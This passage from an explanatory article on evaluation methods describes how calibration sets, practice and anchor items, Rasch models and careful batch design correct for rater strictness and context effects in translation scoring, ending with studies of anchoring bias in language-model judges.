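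A better solution is a *calibration set*, a set of items that every rater scores so that researchers can compare how raters use the scale. In 2022, WMT collected such sets for six language pairs. Each set contained about 100 translated sentences. Between 8 and 17 raters scored each sentence from 0 to 100, seeing the sentences in the same order and with the same surrounding text. Knowles and Lo analysed the results.

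The raters used the scale very differently. In the English–Japanese set, one rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others scored some sentences below 25. Another rater used the slider almost like a three-point scale, giving 53 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, 14 between 31 and 34, and only two others. These clusters were close to tick marks on the slider. In the most extreme case, all of a rater's scores fell between 83 and 87.

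Standardising can't fix such differences, because it moves and stretches a set of scores without changing its shape. It can also magnify noise. The scores between 83 and 87 have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so one point on the slider becomes 1.3 standard deviations. According to earlier work that Knowles and Lo cite, one point may be only six pixels on the screen.

Some raters also disagreed about which translations were better. For English–Japanese, the rank correlation between two raters' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. The medians for the other language pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.48. Adjusting for strictness cannot make two raters agree if they rank the translations differently.

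#### What the common set repairs

Knowles and Lo also compared each rater's raw scores with the same scores standardised batch by batch. If researchers use one mean and one standard deviation for all of a rater's scores, the order can't change and the rank correlation is exactly 1. With separate values for each batch, the correlation was above 0.9 for most raters, and the lowest was 0.76. Some of this reordering could be a valid correction, if a rater really was stricter in some batches than in others, but the data can't show how much.

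With a calibration set, researchers standardise a rater's other scores by subtracting the rater's mean on the set and dividing by their standard deviation on it. If the rater in the opening example averages 60 on the set with a standard deviation of 25, the text's score of 80 becomes 0.8 in both batches. Since raters all score the same sentences in the set, a difference between their means on it comes from the raters.

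The amount of extra work depends on how the sentences are divided among raters. The median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 other sentences, so the calibration set made up less than 3% of their work. The median English–Japanese rater scored only 800 others, so it made up about 11%.

This method assumes that raters use the scale the same way after the calibration set as during it. Knowles and Lo compared ratings from the two stages by eye and found that most raters kept roughly the same range, shape and clusters. But they left deliberately damaged sentences out of this comparison, and the calibration sets contained none.

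They leave open whether raters "calibrate-as-they-go", shifting their scores when the quality of the texts changes. If raters do, the correction is outdated as soon as the batch changes. Suppose the half-incoherent batch makes the rater more generous, so that they give the text 88 instead of 80. Correcting with the calibration set turns 80 into 0.8 and 88 into 1.12, so the whole contrast effect remains in the corrected scores. A calibration set corrects for differences between raters, but not for changes within one rater. The medical experiments, in which a single video shifted experienced examiners' scores, suggest that such changes can happen quickly.

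### Calibration across languages

Comparing translation quality across languages is harder because few people can judge both Zulu and Portuguese. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, addressed this with a calibration set entirely in English. It contained 1,000 pairs, each made up of a machine translation into English and a human translation of the same sentence. Earlier raters had agreed on the score of each pair, and the researchers chose 200 pairs for each point of a five-point scale.

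Professional translators for 14 languages scored this set as well as translations between English and their own language. The researchers then added a fixed correction to each language's scores:

correction = agreed average of the set − average these raters gave it

If the agreed average is 3.0 and a group of raters gives the set an average of 3.2, the correction subtracts 0.2 points from every score they gave. The correction lowered Hindi–English from 4.94 to 4.64 and raised Bulgarian–English from 3.70 to 4.19. Portuguese–English only changed from 4.61 to 4.65, but rose from fifth place to second because other language pairs fell.

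Licht and colleagues had no true scores to check these results against, so they compared them with an automatic measure of how closely each translation matched a human one. The correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.85 across both directions of translation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only 14 languages and the automatic measure is imperfect.

They also tried adjusting the scores so that human translations averaged the same in every language. This helped less, raising the correlation to 0.83. Licht and colleagues argue that a rater's strictness towards excellent translations is weak evidence of their strictness towards mediocre ones. Range–frequency theory gives another reason to avoid relying on excellent items, since low-quality texts in a batch hardly change the score of the best one.

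Corrections of more than half a point tended to go too far. Licht and colleagues suspect that a very high or low score for the set is a poor guide to how the raters treated the real translations. A fixed correction can also push scores off the scale, for example by turning a 4.8 into a 5.1. They therefore proposed a gentler formula for a score x and a positive correction α:

new score = x + tanh(α) × tanh(5 − x)

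The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and never exceeds 1, so no corrected score can pass 5. With α = 0.3, a score of 4.8 becomes 4.86. A matching formula for negative corrections keeps scores from falling below 1.

### Planning batches that need less correction

A calculation can't recover information that the design failed to collect, so several remedies have to be in place before the rating starts.

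The easiest correction is to show each rater the items in a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. With 15 raters, the errors caused by neighbouring items partly cancel when the ratings are averaged, shrinking by a factor of about √15, or nearly four. Where sentences need their context, researchers can shuffle whole documents. Shuffling does not remove a shift that affects the whole batch, because a rater given fifty incoherent stories still reads all fifty, whatever the order.

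Practice items let raters learn the range of quality before their scores count. The teachers in the two story-rating studies said they needed between 5 and 20 stories to settle on a scale, which suggests a practice round of about 20 texts, including the best and worst the rater will see. Knowles and Lo point out that a calibration set can also serve this purpose if everyone scores it first. The evidence for practice items is mostly indirect, and the benefit may fade. The doctors in the video experiments had years of practice, but the examples they saw still shifted their ratings.

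If each point on the scale has a written description, raters can compare a text with the descriptions as well as with the rest of the batch. On the scale Licht and colleagues used, a 3 means that two sentences are mostly equivalent and differ only in unimportant details, and a 4 means that they are paraphrases. The instructions include examples for every level. Agreement between three raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.55 with a four-point version of this scale and 0.43 with a plain five-point scale. But the described scale covered only meaning, which is probably easier to agree on than overall quality, and it had one fewer level. Agreement was also lower with the described scale in 5 of the 12 language directions. The WMT slider had written descriptions too, and raters still used it in the ways described above. Knowles and Lo suggest adding example translations with the scores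 they should receive, and instructions on whether to use the whole slider or stay near the tick marks.

Researchers can use fixed anchor items to measure shifts in a rater's scale, although the audio tests and the essay experiment with model essays showed that these items do not prevent such shifts. If a rater gives the same anchor item 60 in one batch and 70 in another, the ten-point difference estimates how much more lenient the second batch made the rater. The estimate applies mainly to texts similar in quality to the anchor item, so researchers need anchor items at several quality levels.

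The safest design gives every batch an equal mix of systems. Any change in leniency then affects all the systems, and even standardising within batches does little harm, because m and s are about the same everywhere. WMT aimed for this in 2018, when raters scored unconnected sentences. This became much harder when raters began scoring sentences in documents, since a rater who completes 200 sentences in blocks of ten sees only 20 blocks and may never see output from some of the systems. A rater could score the same passage from every system, but Knowles and Lo reject this as too tiring. Equal mixes also make only comparisons within a study more reliable. A very poor system in every batch can still narrow the gaps between the other systems' scores.

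### Linking raters with a Rasch model

When raters can't all score the same items, researchers can connect them through *linking items*, which two or more raters share. They can then estimate quality and strictness together with a *many-facet Rasch model*, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for summaries that people and language models scored from 1 to 5:

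log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

- θ is the quality of the summary.
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on the attribute, such as coherence.
- τ is the threshold between scores c and c + 1, with a separate value for each step.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, the rater's severity is 0.5, the attribute's difficulty is 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.3, so a 4 is e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely as a 3. For a rater whose severity is 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.7, so a 4 is about half as likely as a 3. The model gives each threshold its own value, so unlike standardising, it does not treat the steps of the scale as equal.

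The model needs linking items to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the stories. Suppose Anna rates only good stories and Ben rates only poor ones. If a researcher adds 1 to the quality of every story Ben rated and 1 to Ben's severity, θ − ρ stays the same and the model fits as well as before, so the data can't show whether Ben is strict or the stories are bad. If both also rate ten stories in common, the difference between their scores on those ten determines the difference in severity. Anna and Ben can also be linked through a third rater, Carla, who rates some stories in common with each of them.

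Like a calibration set, the usual model gives each rater one severity for the whole study. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that this value can summarise a rater only if that rater interprets the items consistently, though raters need not agree with one another. A rater who becomes generous after reading gibberish breaks this condition. If gibberish appears only alongside certain stories, the model overestimates the quality of those stories.

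Researchers could instead estimate a separate severity for each rater in each batch, if every batch contains linking items. However, a single severity value moves all of a rater's scores in a batch in the same direction, while range–frequency theory predicts larger gains for weak texts than for strong ones. Letting the thresholds vary between batches would account for these unequal gains, but it requires many more linking items. Raters may also remember a linking item and repeat their earlier score, which would hide a shift in their severity.

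A good statistical fit does not prove that such a model measures quality. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, fitted a related model to scores given by language models, and also had the language models rate answers known to be right or wrong. The statistical model passed the standard convergence checks, but the language models gave correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73% of the time without an answer key, compared with 98% with one.

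### The problem with damaged control items

Deliberately damaged texts test raters' attention well, but they are unusually bad additions to a batch. WMT inserts fluent words into a translation, so a rater has to read the whole sentence to be sure that something is wrong.

Range–frequency theory predicts that even one damaged item raises the scores of the weaker real texts, but in WMT's documents, damaged text lowered the scores of the sentences that followed it. An organiser who adds damaged items therefore can't assume that the other scores will stay the same, or predict whether they will rise or fall.

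Damaged items also distort standardised scores if researchers include them in the mean and standard deviation. For example, a batch might contain 80 real translations with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and 20 damaged ones with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Including the damaged ones raises the standard deviation from 10 to 31, so a system's five-point lead falls from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.16. This shrinks every difference equally if all batches have the same share of damaged items, but if the share varies, the same lead counts for more in some batches than in others.

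Repeating items exactly is a gentler check than adding damaged texts because it doesn't widen the range of quality. In WMT's ratings of unconnected sentences from 2018 to 2020, the scores for an item and its repeat did not differ on average. However, a careless worker who gives everything a 70 passes a test made only of repeats. Asking a factual question about the text, such as what the first character is called, can catch that worker without adding bad prose. If damaged texts are unavoidable, researchers can put them in separate documents near the end of the session, though this checks attention only at the end. Giving every rater the same number of damaged texts at the same positions at least treats the systems alike.

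### Language models as raters

Language models also change their scores when only the context changes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision of one that had received a low score. The low score was random, but seven of the models scored the texts 0.03 to 0.71 points lower when they saw the note. In a follow-up test, neither a warning to ignore the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found that yes-or-no verdicts moved about five percentage points towards the model's earlier verdicts in the same conversation, and that five earlier verdicts had as much influence as fifty. Both results are assimilation, but the direction can depend on the model. When Guerra and colleagues showed models other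 agents' answers alongside the one to be scored, one model gave higher scores if the other answers were correct and lower scores if they were wrong, while four models did the opposite.

Researchers can start a new prompt for every item when the rater is a model, a remedy they don't have for people. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items, because repeated grading in batches removes the problem slowly. After a majority vote over nine different orders of each batch, more than half of the changed decisions remained. Grading each item alone stops the rest of the batch from affecting the verdict, but it doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate, and it doesn't help if the prompt itself contains a misleading cue. Repeating the same request won't reveal such a cue either. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi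 (2026) asked the model Perplexity Decider which of two short texts was funnier. Its choice changed in at most 0.08% of cases when they repeated the request, but in 40% when they swapped made-up claims about which text other readers preferred.

### What to report about the batches

Readers can judge whether the surrounding items might have affected a result only if a study describes them. A useful description includes:

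- the number of items each rater scored, including the smallest and largest numbers, since an average hides workers who rated only one or two;
- the share of each batch that came from each system, from human writers and from damaged control items;
- whether raters shared an order, and whether they could see several items at once or change earlier scores;
- any practice items, anchor items or example scores the raters saw;
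- the raw averages next to the standardised ones, with a note on which scores supplied the mean and standard deviation;
- the scores of any repeated or linking items in each batch, which show directly whether raters' standards moved.

Researchers should also publish each individual score with an anonymous rater code, the batch and the item's position. Without this information, other researchers can't test for a batch effect or apply a better correction later. Knowles and Lo had to discard some pairs of WMT scores because the published ratings were not always in their original order. They also found that the data for the 2019 document ratings lacked some of the control items the organisers had described.
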